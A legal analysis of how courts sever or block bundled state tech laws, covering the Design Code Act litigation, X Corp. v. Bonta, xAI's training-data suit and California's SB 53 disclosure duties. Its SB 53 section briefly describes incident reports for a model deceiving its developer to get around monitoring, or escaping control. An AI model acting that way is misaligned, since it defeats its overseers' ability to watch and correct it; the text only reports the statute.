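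| Connecticut SB 5 | Section 1-3 of the general statutes; no clause in the act | Other provisions and other applications | None in the text, but courts have added a test of mutual dependence |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Proposed section 13-72b-109 | The rest of the chapter, without the invalid provision or application | One sentence applies after "a final decision"; another calls the provisions severable without that condition |
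| Illinois acts in general | Section 1.31 of the Statute on Statutes | Other provisions and other applications | Only those that can take effect without the invalid part; an act may opt out |

The word "application" in most of these texts lets a court keep a provision in force for some people or situations but not others. For instance, a court might hold that a state cannot make a developer publish its opinion on a disputed question but can still make it publish its testing procedures. New York's clause mentions only pieces of text. A New York court could still sever an application, but the state would have to rely on case law to argue for it.

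Utah's first sentence does not cover preliminary injunctions. Its second, which says only that the chapter's provisions "are severable," would have helped with those. The California and Connecticut texts apply when a court has held something "invalid," and a judge granting a preliminary injunction has not quite done that. Courts consider severability at that stage anyway, as both rounds of the Age-Appropriate Design Code case show.

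The California Legislature's *SB 53* also shows how the tests would work within a frontier statute. Suppose a court held that the state cannot force large developers to publish a safety framework. The ban on misleading statements about the framework would then have much less to apply to, and the duty to comply with the framework would be in doubt for the same reason. The duty to report critical safety incidents would be unaffected, because those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and do not depend on the framework.

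The whistleblower rules would probably survive too. They are in the Labor Code, in a different part of the act, but they take their definitions of "frontier developer" and "foundation model" from the chapter that contains the publication duty. If a court struck down only that duty, the definitions would remain. If it blocked the whole chapter, the whistleblower rules would rely on definitions in a chapter that the state could no longer enforce. A court could avoid this by leaving the definitions in place, since definitions alone impose no duties. Connecticut's whistleblower section doesn't have this problem.

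### Three federal cases

Federal severability law would apply directly if Congress passed a bundled statute. It does not govern state acts, but state and federal judges borrow from each other.

The standard federal test comes from *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it required them to give hiring preference to workers who had lost their jobs at other carriers. The same part of the law included an unconstitutional provision that let either house of Congress veto the Labor Department's regulations. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the airlines' argument that the hiring duty had to fall with the veto. It held that the rest of a statute survives if it can function as Congress intended, unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted it alone. The hiring duty was detailed enough to work without a veto that Congress might never have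 used.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), by contrast, the Court struck down the whole act. The 1992 law barred states from authorizing sports betting, and the Court held that Congress cannot give state legislatures such orders. It also struck down the law's bans on state-run sports lotteries, on betting businesses that operate under state law, and on advertising for either. It reasoned that Congress had meant the bans to work together, and that keeping only some of them would have produced odd results, such as a federal ban on advertising something that was now legal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the majority had struck down more of the law than it needed to.

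The third case, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), involved speech. A 1991 law bans most automated calls to cell phones, and in 2015 Congress added an exception for calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make such calls argued that the exception made the law content-based. They won that argument, but seven justices agreed to strike only the exception. The ban remained, so the consultants still could not make their calls. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that constitutional litigation "is not a game of gotcha against Congress," in which one flaw invalidates an otherwise valid law.

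Someone attacking an entire bundled statute would want to cite *Murphy*, but the sports betting law in that case was a short act about a single activity, and each of its bans supported the others. The robocall law had stood for 24 years before Congress added the unconstitutional exception, so it was easy to believe that Congress wanted the law without the exception. Connecticut's act falls between the two. The legislature passed all its parts on the same day, as with the betting law, but they have little to do with each other.

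### *Reno v. ACLU*

The closest historical parallel is the federal Telecommunications Act of 1996, which combined rules on telephone competition and online indecency with the liability protection that social media companies still rely on.

Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996 mainly to increase competition in telephone service, cable and broadcasting. Senator James Exon proposed criminal penalties for exposing children to indecent material online, and the Senate added them to the bill. The House preferred a proposal by Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden to protect online services from lawsuits to encourage them to moderate content themselves. The final bill included both under one title, the Communications Decency Act, and the Cox and Wyden proposal became Section 230.

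The American Civil Liberties Union and 19 other plaintiffs sued as soon as President Bill Clinton signed the act. They challenged two of the crimes it created, each punishable by up to two years in prison. One was knowingly sending "obscene or indecent" messages to anyone under 18. The other was sending or displaying "patently offensive" sexual material in a way that made it available to minors. The plaintiffs argued that websites in 1996 had no good way to tell children from adults, so the law would in effect restrict what adults could say to each other.

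A three-judge federal panel in Philadelphia blocked the indecency rules in June 1996 but expressly let the government keep prosecuting obscenity and child pornography. The Supreme Court affirmed in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), holding that the rules suppressed a large amount of speech that adults have a right to send and receive.

The rules were part of the Communications Act of 1934, which has a severability clause. The Court deleted "or indecent" from the first crime and kept the ban on obscene messages, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity and Congress had named the two separately. The government also asked the Court to preserve the second crime wherever the Constitution allowed it. The Court refused because the text did not indicate where to draw the line, and drawing it would have meant writing a new law.

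The rest of the Telecommunications Act was never in danger. Section 230 survived even though Congress had placed it in the same title as the rules the Court struck down. In November 1997, less than five months after *Reno*, a federal appeals court relied on Section 230 to protect America Online from a suit over its users' posts.

This is encouraging for frontier provisions, because Section 230 was more closely related to the indecency rules than a whistleblower section is to a rule about chatbots. Both parts of the Communications Decency Act dealt with what children might see online. A lawyer could argue that Congress would never have given online companies such broad protection without the criminal penalties that came with it. The bill's history would have offered some support, and the argument is about as good as the one against Connecticut's section 2.

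The Court also noted that six of the act's seven titles came out of extensive hearings, while legislators had added the speech rules in the Communications Decency Act after the hearings or during floor debate. Connecticut legislators likewise added their social media rules by amendment on the day of the Senate vote. A late addition is easier to remove because the rest of the bill existed without it.

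The plaintiffs in *Reno* did not want the whole act struck down. America Online, a plaintiff in a companion case heard together with the ACLU's, had good reason to want Section 230 to survive. An AI developer suing over a bundled statute might dislike the frontier provision as much as the chatbot rule and ask the court to block both. *Reno* is therefore good evidence that courts can separate a speech rule from the provisions enacted with it, but weaker evidence of what they will do when a well-funded plaintiff argues that they should not.

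### Are the courts guessing?

Critics of severability law object that judges cannot know what a legislature would have done. Justice Clarence Thomas voted with the majority in *Murphy* but wrote separately to criticize the "nebulous inquiry into hypothetical congressional intent." Legislators vote for a bill for many different reasons, and most have never thought about which parts they would keep if a court removed the others. In Connecticut, even interviewing every legislator might not reveal whether Governor Lamont would have signed the frontier section alone.

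In *Severability of Statutes* (2011), Tom Campbell, a law professor and former congressman, makes the radical argument that a court should strike down a whole act if any part is invalid, because removing only that part leaves a law that no legislature passed. The legislature could then decide what to reenact. For a bundled statute like SB 5, one defective warning label would void every rule, and the frontier section would have to get through both chambers and past the governor again.

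Thomas argued instead that courts do not erase statutes. They decline to enforce an unconstitutional provision against the person in front of them, and the other provisions stay as they were unless someone with standing challenges those too. Law professor Kevin Walsh had defended a similar approach in *Partial Unconstitutionality* (2010). Under this view, a judge who blocked Connecticut's social media warning would have no reason to consider the whistleblower provisions.

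Some statutes are bargains, and enforcing half of one can be unfair to the side that lost its half. California's cities accepted, or at least had to live with, a law that dissolved their redevelopment agencies but came with a way to keep them. After *Matosantos*, only the dissolution remained. Asking what the legislature intended at least gives a court a chance to notice when this has happened.

Kavanaugh took a middle position in the robocall case. He agreed that judges are badly placed to reconstruct what an earlier Congress would have wanted, and concluded that they should follow a severability clause where Congress has written one and otherwise presume severability. The presumption will sometimes preserve only half of a legislative bargain, but a legislature can write an inseverability clause in advance or repeal what is left. This seems to allocate the risk better than Campbell's approach,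 because it does not suspend rules that nobody has shown to be unconstitutional.

Even Thomas's approach would not protect a frontier provision from every plaintiff. A social media platform that trains no large models has no stake in section 2 of the Connecticut act, but a company that trains such models and also runs a companion chatbot could challenge both sets of rules in the same complaint. It would need a separate constitutional argument against each.

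## Can one challenge reach every provision at once?

One challenge can block every provision at once, but so far only temporarily. Judge Beth Labson Freeman twice enjoined California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in full, but the Ninth Circuit undid most of both injunctions, mainly because the challenger, NetChoice, had not proved enough. NetChoice can therefore try some of the same arguments again.

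### What a facial challenger has to prove

Both reversals relied on the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). That case concerned 2021 Florida and Texas laws that limited how large internet platforms remove, rank and label users' posts. NetChoice and the CCIA brought facial challenges, and the lower courts disagreed about whether arranging other people's posts is speech. All nine justices voted to send both cases back because nobody had worked out what else the laws covered.

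Under Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, a court must first identify all the activities a law regulates, and by which companies. It must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment. The law is invalid on its face only if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, judged against its "plainly legitimate sweep." The arguments in the Florida and Texas cases had been about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. No one had established whether the laws also covered services like direct messaging, where the First Amendment analysis might be different.

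Suppose a law covers 1,000 online businesses and violates the rights of 50 news sites, but lawfully regulates 950 shops, banks and taxi apps. A facial challenge would probably fail, even though each news site could win an as-applied challenge. The Court set no numerical cutoff, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to a site with a billion users than to one with a thousand.

The challenger has the burden of showing both how far the law reaches and how much of that reach is unconstitutional. If a court then finds the law content-based, the burden of justifying it shifts to the state. A challenger would therefore like to find one defect that is present every time the law applies, as Judge Mendez did in California's deepfake law, AB 2839.

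### The Florida case since *Moody*

The Florida case went back to Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, in Tallahassee. In his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on June 18, he wrote that the law is unconstitutional "in substantial respects," but he refused to rule for the trade groups without a trial. The law covers more than what people usually call social media, and the two sides still disputed the facts about its full range after they had finished gathering evidence.

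The trade groups had tried to make their task easier by adding a claim they called as-applied, limited to their own members' websites when those sites curate users' posts. Hinkle held that the claim still concerned a whole class of companies and activities, so the groups had to meet the facial standard for that class.

One of the rules bars platforms from using algorithms to place posts by or about a candidate ahead of or below other posts. Every post in a feed is ahead of or below another, so Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court for requiring a trial anyway. That criticism is fair for this rule, but part of the delay comes from the trade groups' decision to challenge so much of the law at once. Hinkle wrote that a single platform might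 well have won without a trial if it had argued only that this rule and one other were too vague.

The trial was due to begin on September 8, 2026, according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*, and no result had been reported by early December. Meanwhile, both sides have continued to observe the 2021 injunction, as the Eleventh Circuit narrowed it in 2022. That court reviewed the law rule by rule and kept most of the challenged rules blocked, but allowed three disclosure requirements, including one to publish content standards.

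Florida's separate law on minors' accounts, HB 3, has moved faster. The Eleventh Circuit overturned the injunction against it 3-0 on October 14, 2026 (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*).

### How one invalid duty brought down the Design Code Act

The Design Code Act has 18 numbered rules, ten of them duties and eight of them prohibitions. The central duty was to write a risk assessment for every online service that children were likely to use. A business had to consider whether the service's design could harm children, for instance by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk before any child used it. Other rules are narrower, such as the one requiring a service that lets a parent track a child's location to give the child an obvious signal when the child is being tracked.

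A business that broke any of the rules faced a penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if it did so intentionally. But if the business was in "substantial compliance" with the risk-assessment duty, the attorney general had to notify it of the violation and give it 90 days to fix the problem before suing. This notice-and-cure provision tied enforcement of all the rules to the risk-assessment duty.

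NetChoice challenged 13 of the 18 rules. On September 18, 2023, Freeman found that all 13 probably violated the First Amendment. She could have blocked only those 13, but she reasoned that the act could not work without the requirement to write risk assessments, because the cure period depended on it and the state could not enforce any rule as the legislature had planned without the cure period. She therefore blocked the whole act, including a working group of experts that was supposed to advise the legislature on children's privacy.

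### The 2024 appeal and compelled speech

On August 16, 2024, about six weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit agreed with Freeman about the risk assessments and with very little else.

California had argued that the assessments did not force anyone to express a message and were confidential. The judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government. They also concluded that a business could not assess the risk of harmful content without giving an opinion on what is harmful. California's own example was a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material on the subject. To decide whether that is a risk, the business would have to decide which material about eating disorders is bad for children, and the act would then require it to address that material. In the court's view, this made private companies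 act as censors for the state.

The court applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the assessments as commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and they required opinions on controversial public issues. The *Zauderer* test did not apply either, because an opinion about what harms children is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. California also had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters and teaching parents to use them.

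This holding would be a problem for a duty like the "child protection plan" in Utah's failed HB 286, although courts in Utah, which is outside the Ninth Circuit, would not have to follow it. But the court also wrote that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from a company's services might be acceptable, and that it objected to this one because the risk was children's exposure to disfavored speech. A state defending a frontier provision would quote that passage.

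The facial challenge to the assessments succeeded because every business that wrote one had to ask the same question about harmful content. Most of the other rules had no such common defect. Freeman had considered how they might affect social media companies, which are only some of the businesses the act covers, so the Ninth Circuit vacated her order on those rules and told her to apply *Moody*.

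California had also argued that the assessment duty was incidental to an act that mostly regulates conduct. The judges answered that a state cannot protect a rule from a facial challenge by "bundling it with other, separate provisions" that raise no First Amendment issue. This reasoning should help frontier provisions. If a court judges each rule separately, an invalid chatbot rule does not make a harmless whistleblower section unconstitutional, even though the whistleblower section cannot save the chatbot rule. The whistleblower section is then at risk only if the court finds that it cannot be severed.

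On severability, the Ninth Circuit kept the injunction against the provisions that explicitly mention the assessments, including the cure period and the duty to give the assessments to the attorney general, because their wording no longer made sense without the assessments. The judges saw no reason why the expert working group could not continue. They were also unconvinced that losing the cure period made the rest of the act unenforceable, since a business can signal to a child that someone is tracking them whether or not it has 90 days to correct a mistake. But they called this "a much closer question" than Freeman had assumed and did not settle it.

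### The second injunction

NetChoice returned to Freeman in November 2024 with a broader argument, this time against the act's coverage definition. The act applies to businesses whose online services are "likely to be accessed by children," and NetChoice said that this phrase singles out speech by its content. Every rule in the act depends on that definition. If the definition is content-based, NetChoice argued, every rule faces strict scrutiny every time it applies, and California has to justify the whole act at once.

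Freeman agreed. She pointed out that the definition refers to things like cartoons, games and celebrities who appeal to children, and thought nobody could apply it without looking at what a business publishes (*Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 13, 2025). California compared the act to a city's rules on billboards, which the Supreme Court had found content-neutral even though officials had to read a sign to tell whether it advertised something on the premises. Freeman answered that those officials read the sign only to determine where it stood relative to the thing advertised, whereas the Design Code Act concerned the content's effect on children.

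Her second reason for blocking the whole act was that the legislature might not have passed the rest of it without the 90-day cure period, which was already blocked. She also blocked seven rules individually, in case an appeals court insisted on judging the act rule by rule.

NetChoice also challenged the entire act under Section 230, a federal children's privacy law, and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. Freeman found that none of these arguments was likely to succeed, partly because the lawyers had said little about them.

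### How the three routes fared in 2026

By this point, NetChoice had tried three routes from a flaw in one part of the act to an injunction against all of it:

- a coverage definition that is content-based, so that every rule that uses it faces strict scrutiny;
- an enforcement clause that depends on an invalid duty, so that the state cannot enforce the other rules as planned;
- a finding that the legislature would not have passed the rest of the act without the invalid part.

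The same three appeals judges ruled on the second injunction on March 12, 2026, and NetChoice did not obtain an injunction against the whole act by any of the routes.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the coverage argument because a business is covered if it meets any one of the definition's six indicators. Some indicators depend on content, such as the one about cartoons and celebrities, but two depend only on whether a significant number of children use the service, which a business can often tell from data it already has. California gave the examples of Lyft, Venmo and StubHub. If enough teenagers use a ride-hailing app, the act covers it regardless of what the app publishes.

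NetChoice did not address these examples directly. The judges acknowledged that perhaps few children use such services, but the record contained no evidence either way, and it was NetChoice's job to provide some. California was partly responsible for the gap. By Freeman's account, it had given her no example of how the act might apply to anything other than speech. A state that waits until the appeal to offer such examples can lose a year, as California did.

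Trial judges in Arkansas, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah have accepted arguments like NetChoice's. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those cases because the laws specifically targeted social media, and most of their definitions separated sites for socializing from sites for news or shopping. The coverage argument therefore still threatens social media laws outside the Ninth Circuit. It is a much smaller threat to a frontier provision like Connecticut's, which defines its own coverage by computing power.

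The judges told Freeman to look again at the scope of the Design Code Act's definition, but they did not hold that the definition is content-neutral. They also conceded that listing everything a broad internet law covers might be "unrealistic." This result is uncomfortable because a legislature can make its law harder to challenge by applying it to more businesses. Individual companies can still bring as-applied challenges, though, and the court more or less advised NetChoice to bring one for its members.

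In 2023, Freeman treated the enforcement clause's cure period as something the rest of the act needed in order to function. By 2026, the two sides disputed only whether the legislature would have wanted the act without it, which is California's test of volitional separability. The second and third routes had therefore become one.

NetChoice argued that the cure period made the act acceptable. Without it, NetChoice said, a law meant to encourage compliance became a "punitive, strict liability regime" in which a business could owe millions of dollars for an honest mistake. The judges doubted this because the act penalizes only negligent or intentional violations, and the state would presumably have to prove negligence or intent in court. An honest mistake by a careful business would seem to carry no penalty. But the lawyers had not developed this point, so the court did not decide it.

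NetChoice's main evidence was the order of events in August 2022:

| Date | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|
| August 1 | The legislature sent a version with no cure period to the "suspense file," where it holds bills for a review of their cost |
| August 11 | An amendment added a cure period of 45 days |
| August 22 | Another amendment extended it to 90 days |

The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. Freeman thought it significant that legislators had seen versions with no cure period or a shorter one, and had passed none of them until the bill included a 90-day period.

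The appeals judges thought she had inferred too much from this. The August amendments also changed the rules on age estimation and manipulative design, and they exempted broadband providers, telecommunications services and physical products. Any of those changes might have won over the doubters. Exempting broadband providers, for example, could have ended some well-funded opposition. The dates are equally consistent with NetChoice's explanation and several others.

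The judges also thought that Freeman might have given too little weight to California's evidence. In the act's findings, the legislature declared that companies should put children's privacy and safety first. According to a committee report, earlier laws let platforms treat everyone as an adult unless they actually knew that a user was a child, and the legislature may have wanted to close that gap with or without a cure period. California told the court in the first appeal that the cure period was a reward for writing risk assessments, and it could now add that there is nothing left to reward because nobody has to write them. NetChoice could fairly reply that businesses lost a real protection, whatever its original purpose.

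The evidence of the legislature's intent was inconclusive, and the two courts disagreed largely about which side should lose as a result. Freeman wrote that she could not find that the blocked provisions "were not of critical importance" to the act, so she blocked the whole act. The Ninth Circuit could not tell either, but it lifted the block because a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win.

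This may be the most useful part of the ruling for a bundled statute. It is usually impossible to know for certain what a legislature would have done without one of the statute's provisions. If that uncertainty counts against the challenger, as it does in the Ninth Circuit, a frontier AI provision should normally stay in force while the case continues.

### What is still blocked

NetChoice did win on vagueness. The appeals judges kept five rules blocked, four on how businesses use children's data and one on "dark patterns," designs that manipulate users. Some of these rules forbid practices that are "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and others make exceptions for practices in the "best interests of children." The judges asked whether lost sleep or hurt feelings would count as detrimental, and found no answer in the act. California pointed out that family courts apply a "best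 interests" standard all the time, but a family court judges what is best for one child after hearing evidence about that child, whereas a website would have to decide in advance for all its young users.

These vagueness claims succeeded without the full list of applications that *Moody* requires for other First Amendment claims. Vagueness is therefore easier to win on, but it works only against vague rules, so NetChoice could not use it to challenge the clearly worded ones.

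The table shows what each ruling did to the act.

| Provisions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, related duties and the cure period | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Four limits on data use, and the ban on dark patterns | Blocked | Unblocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Estimating users' ages | Blocked | Unblocked | Blocked | Unblocked |
| Private settings by default, and clearly worded policies | Blocked | Unblocked | Blocked | Unblocked |
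| Enforcing the company's own published policies | Blocked | Unblocked | Blocked | Unclear |
| Five rules that NetChoice never challenged individually | Blocked | Unblocked | Blocked | Unblocked |

It is unclear whether the rule on published policies is still blocked. California did not appeal that part of Freeman's order, but the Ninth Circuit vacated everything in the order except the block on the five vague rules, according to the end of its opinion.

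Both sides called the 2026 ruling a victory. NetChoice says that five of the six provisions at issue in that appeal are still blocked. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), from a privacy group that supports the act, describes the ruling as the court's third "rebuke" of NetChoice's tactics. Of all 18 provisions in the act, nine are blocked, eight are not, and one is uncertain. The law firm Cooley, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), considers several of the blocked provisions among the most consequential. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warns that two of the revived provisions, on age estimation and default privacy settings, could burden businesses.

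The case is now back with Freeman, who has several questions to answer:

- What does the coverage definition cover, and how much of that is protected speech?
- Does the age-estimation rule make businesses judge content, given that they can avoid it by treating every user as a child for privacy purposes?
- Would the legislature have passed the act without the cure period?

NetChoice can also pursue its as-applied claims and the three arguments based on federal law and interstate commerce, which the Ninth Circuit did not consider. So every way of challenging the whole act remains open in principle, though NetChoice would need much better evidence to use them.

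### How long the unchallenged rules went unenforced

The damage is clearest in what happened to the five rules that NetChoice never challenged individually. They include the tracking signal, limits on collecting a child's precise location, and a duty to give children tools for reporting privacy concerns. No court has held these rules valid or found anything wrong with them.

They were supposed to take effect on July 1, 2024. The second injunction ended with the ruling of March 12, 2026, so they were out of action for 619 days, or a little over 20 months. The time divides into three periods:

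| Period | Days | Why the state was not enforcing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 to August 16, 2024 | 46 | The first injunction |
| August 16, 2024 to March 13, 2025 | 209 | For at least part of this time, the state had agreed to wait |
| March 13, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | 364 | The second injunction |

Appeals court rulings usually take effect a few weeks after the judges issue them, so the injunctions probably lasted slightly longer than this. About a third of the delay came after the Ninth Circuit had ruled that the first injunction was too broad. After the January 2025 hearing, California promised not to enforce the unblocked rules until April 5, to give Freeman time to write her decision. The state had good reasons to cooperate, but its promise had the same effect on children's privacy as an injunction.

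This case shows how long it can take to correct a court's mistake in blocking an entire statute, but one act before one trial judge cannot show how often courts make that mistake. If the same thing happened to a bundled statute, a duty to report critical safety incidents could produce no reports for 20 months, and winning on appeal would not by itself give the state the missing information. Whistleblower protections would be somewhat less exposed, because some employees could still rely on other laws against retaliation.

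The delay may also have continued after March 2026. Holland & Knight noted that California might again agree to delay enforcement if NetChoice renewed its challenge, which could leave the act unenforced for some time. As of July 2026, NetChoice's timeline of the case listed no further rulings.

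## Could frontier provisions be struck down on their own?

A court could block part of a frontier law even if the legislature had passed it without any chatbot or deepfake rule. The duties most at risk require a developer to publish its own judgment of how dangerous its models are. Nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53. But the Ninth Circuit has blocked disclosure duties in several other California laws since 2024, and it is now considering one that applies to AI developers.

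### What SB 53 requires developers to say

SB 53 imposes several kinds of duty, and a court would probably not apply the same test to all of them. No court has ruled on any of them yet, so the last column of this table is a prediction.

| Duty | Who must comply | Does it compel speech? | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | Yes, to the public, though following the framework is conduct | Disputed, from *Zauderer* to strict scrutiny |
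| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Yes, to the public | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Publish summaries of each new model's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | Yes, to the public | Disputed, with a real chance of strict scrutiny |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of the risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Yes, to the state only | Disputed |
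| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Yes, to the state only | *Central Hudson* or something more lenient |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No, but it restricts speech | Lenient for sales claims, possibly strict for other statements |
| Do not punish whistleblowers, and tell staff their rights | All frontier developers | Only the notice to staff | Ordinary review for the ban, *Zauderer* for the notice |

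The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased models. The act does not set the thresholds, so a company could choose very high ones, publish them and follow them.

When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report. Much of the report is routine information, such as the release date, supported languages, and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, which is closer to giving an opinion.

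The incident reports mostly concern events, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. Reports of deception take more judgment. A developer must file one if a model deceives it to get around monitoring, and the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." Incident reports are confidential, which helps the state a little, although the Ninth Circuit held in the Design Code case that the First Amendment can apply even to a report that only the government reads. Judges would also be wary of a theory that cast doubt on all the accident reports that regulators collect in many industries.

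SB 53's ban on false statements is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than it looks. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so California can stop a developer from deceiving its customers. But the ban also covers non-commercial statements, such as a chief executive telling a conference that catastrophic AI risk is a myth and that her own company's models prove it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals, and most of the justices declined to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false. A judge could therefore treat SB 53's ban as a content-based rule about one topic, much as Judge Mendez treated the deepfake law AB 2839. However, the act exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which should cover most sincere opinions.

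The whistleblower rules are the least likely to be struck down, because punishing an employee is conduct rather than speech and the required notice only tells staff what the law is. A ruling against compelled disclosure would therefore have little effect on Connecticut's section 2.

### When a true statement is controversial

The Supreme Court made required disclosures harder to defend in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which encourage women not to have abortions, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, partly because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own. The Court also called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial'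 topic."

Companies have since argued that a disclosure can be true and still fail *Zauderer* if its subject is divisive. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe mixed results in the Ninth Circuit. In 2019, the court upheld a city ordinance that required shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. It acknowledged that people disagreed about the danger but thought the ordinance did not force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

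Experts also disagree, often sharply, about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a disclosure controversial, SB 53's risk summaries may not qualify for *Zauderer*. California can reasonably reply that the glyphosate warning required sellers to repeat a conclusion they rejected, whereas SB 53 lets a developer that thinks its model is harmless say so, provided its assessment supports that.

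### X Corp. v. Bonta

The precedent that should most worry SB 53's defenders concerns social media. California's AB 587, which the legislature passed in 2022, required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on how they moderate content, but did not tell them what to remove. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, platforms had to explain how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give statistics on the posts they had flagged in those categories.

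The trial judge thought the reports were factual disclosures and allowed the requirement under *Zauderer*. On September 4, 2024, a unanimous panel reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The panel held that the reports were probably noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement failed. Techdirt's *Elon Musk Wins An Actual First Amendment Fight* points out that the same three judges had just blocked the Design Code's risk assessments.

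Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, quotes the central passage, in which the panel reasoned that a platform's view on whether certain posts about election fraud are misinformation is a sensitive opinion, and that writing it into a policy does not make it commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold note, however, that the panel suggested a state could require platforms to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. AB 587 was a problem because California chose the content categories, which were highly contentious politically.

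The panel sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest of AB 587 could survive, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The two sides settled in February 2025, before he decided. California gave up the requirement for category reports, and the duty to post terms of service stayed in force.

A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that California has done the same thing again by defining "catastrophic risk," listing the kinds of harm that count, and requiring companies to explain how they handle them. Even a developer whose leaders think a model escaping human control is science fiction must describe how it assesses that possibility.

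I expect the state's answer to be stronger here than it was for AB 587. A platform's moderation policy is largely a set of opinions about other people's speech, and judges see a threat of censorship when a state asks about it. SB 53 requires companies to disclose what their own products can do and how they keep them under control. The word "misinformation" also carries a political accusation that "expert-level help with a biological weapon" does not.

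### The suit over training data

AB 2013, the subject of xAI's lawsuit, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that offers generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data it used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether any of the data is copyrighted, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

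xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued three days before the act took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and simply posted their summaries, which were fairly general. xAI made three claims:

- The act compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It destroys the value of trade secrets, which are a form of property, so the Fifth Amendment requires the state to pay for them.
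- It is too vague for a developer to know what it must disclose.

The property claim has some force against AB 2013 because the act covers models released as far back as 2022, before developers knew they would have to disclose anything. It would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

On the free-speech claim, xAI argued that California's real aim was to remove bias from training data and so influence what models output. Judge Bernal rejected this argument on March 4, 2026, in the order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes at length. The language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and the act itself doesn't mention bias. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, even though they don't advertise anything, because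 they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone looking for medical information might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

That left the choice between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would seem to point to *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases on misleading advertising, and AB 2013 is not about advertising. He therefore chose *Central Hudson*.

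Applying *Central Hudson* did not change the result, but it made California's position less secure because xAI can still try to prove that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the act demands more than it needs to. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything from the summaries, but he left both questions for a fuller record. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, because the twelve topics explain what "high-level summary" means. xAI objected that the act does not define "dataset," but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

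xAI appealed. Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, calls it the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. In his summary, xAI compares its training data to the formula for Coca-Cola, and the act's supporters compare the required summary to an ingredient label. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

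xAI brought an as-applied challenge, so an injunction would directly protect only xAI. The reasoning could reach much further. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, but lawyers there would certainly cite it.

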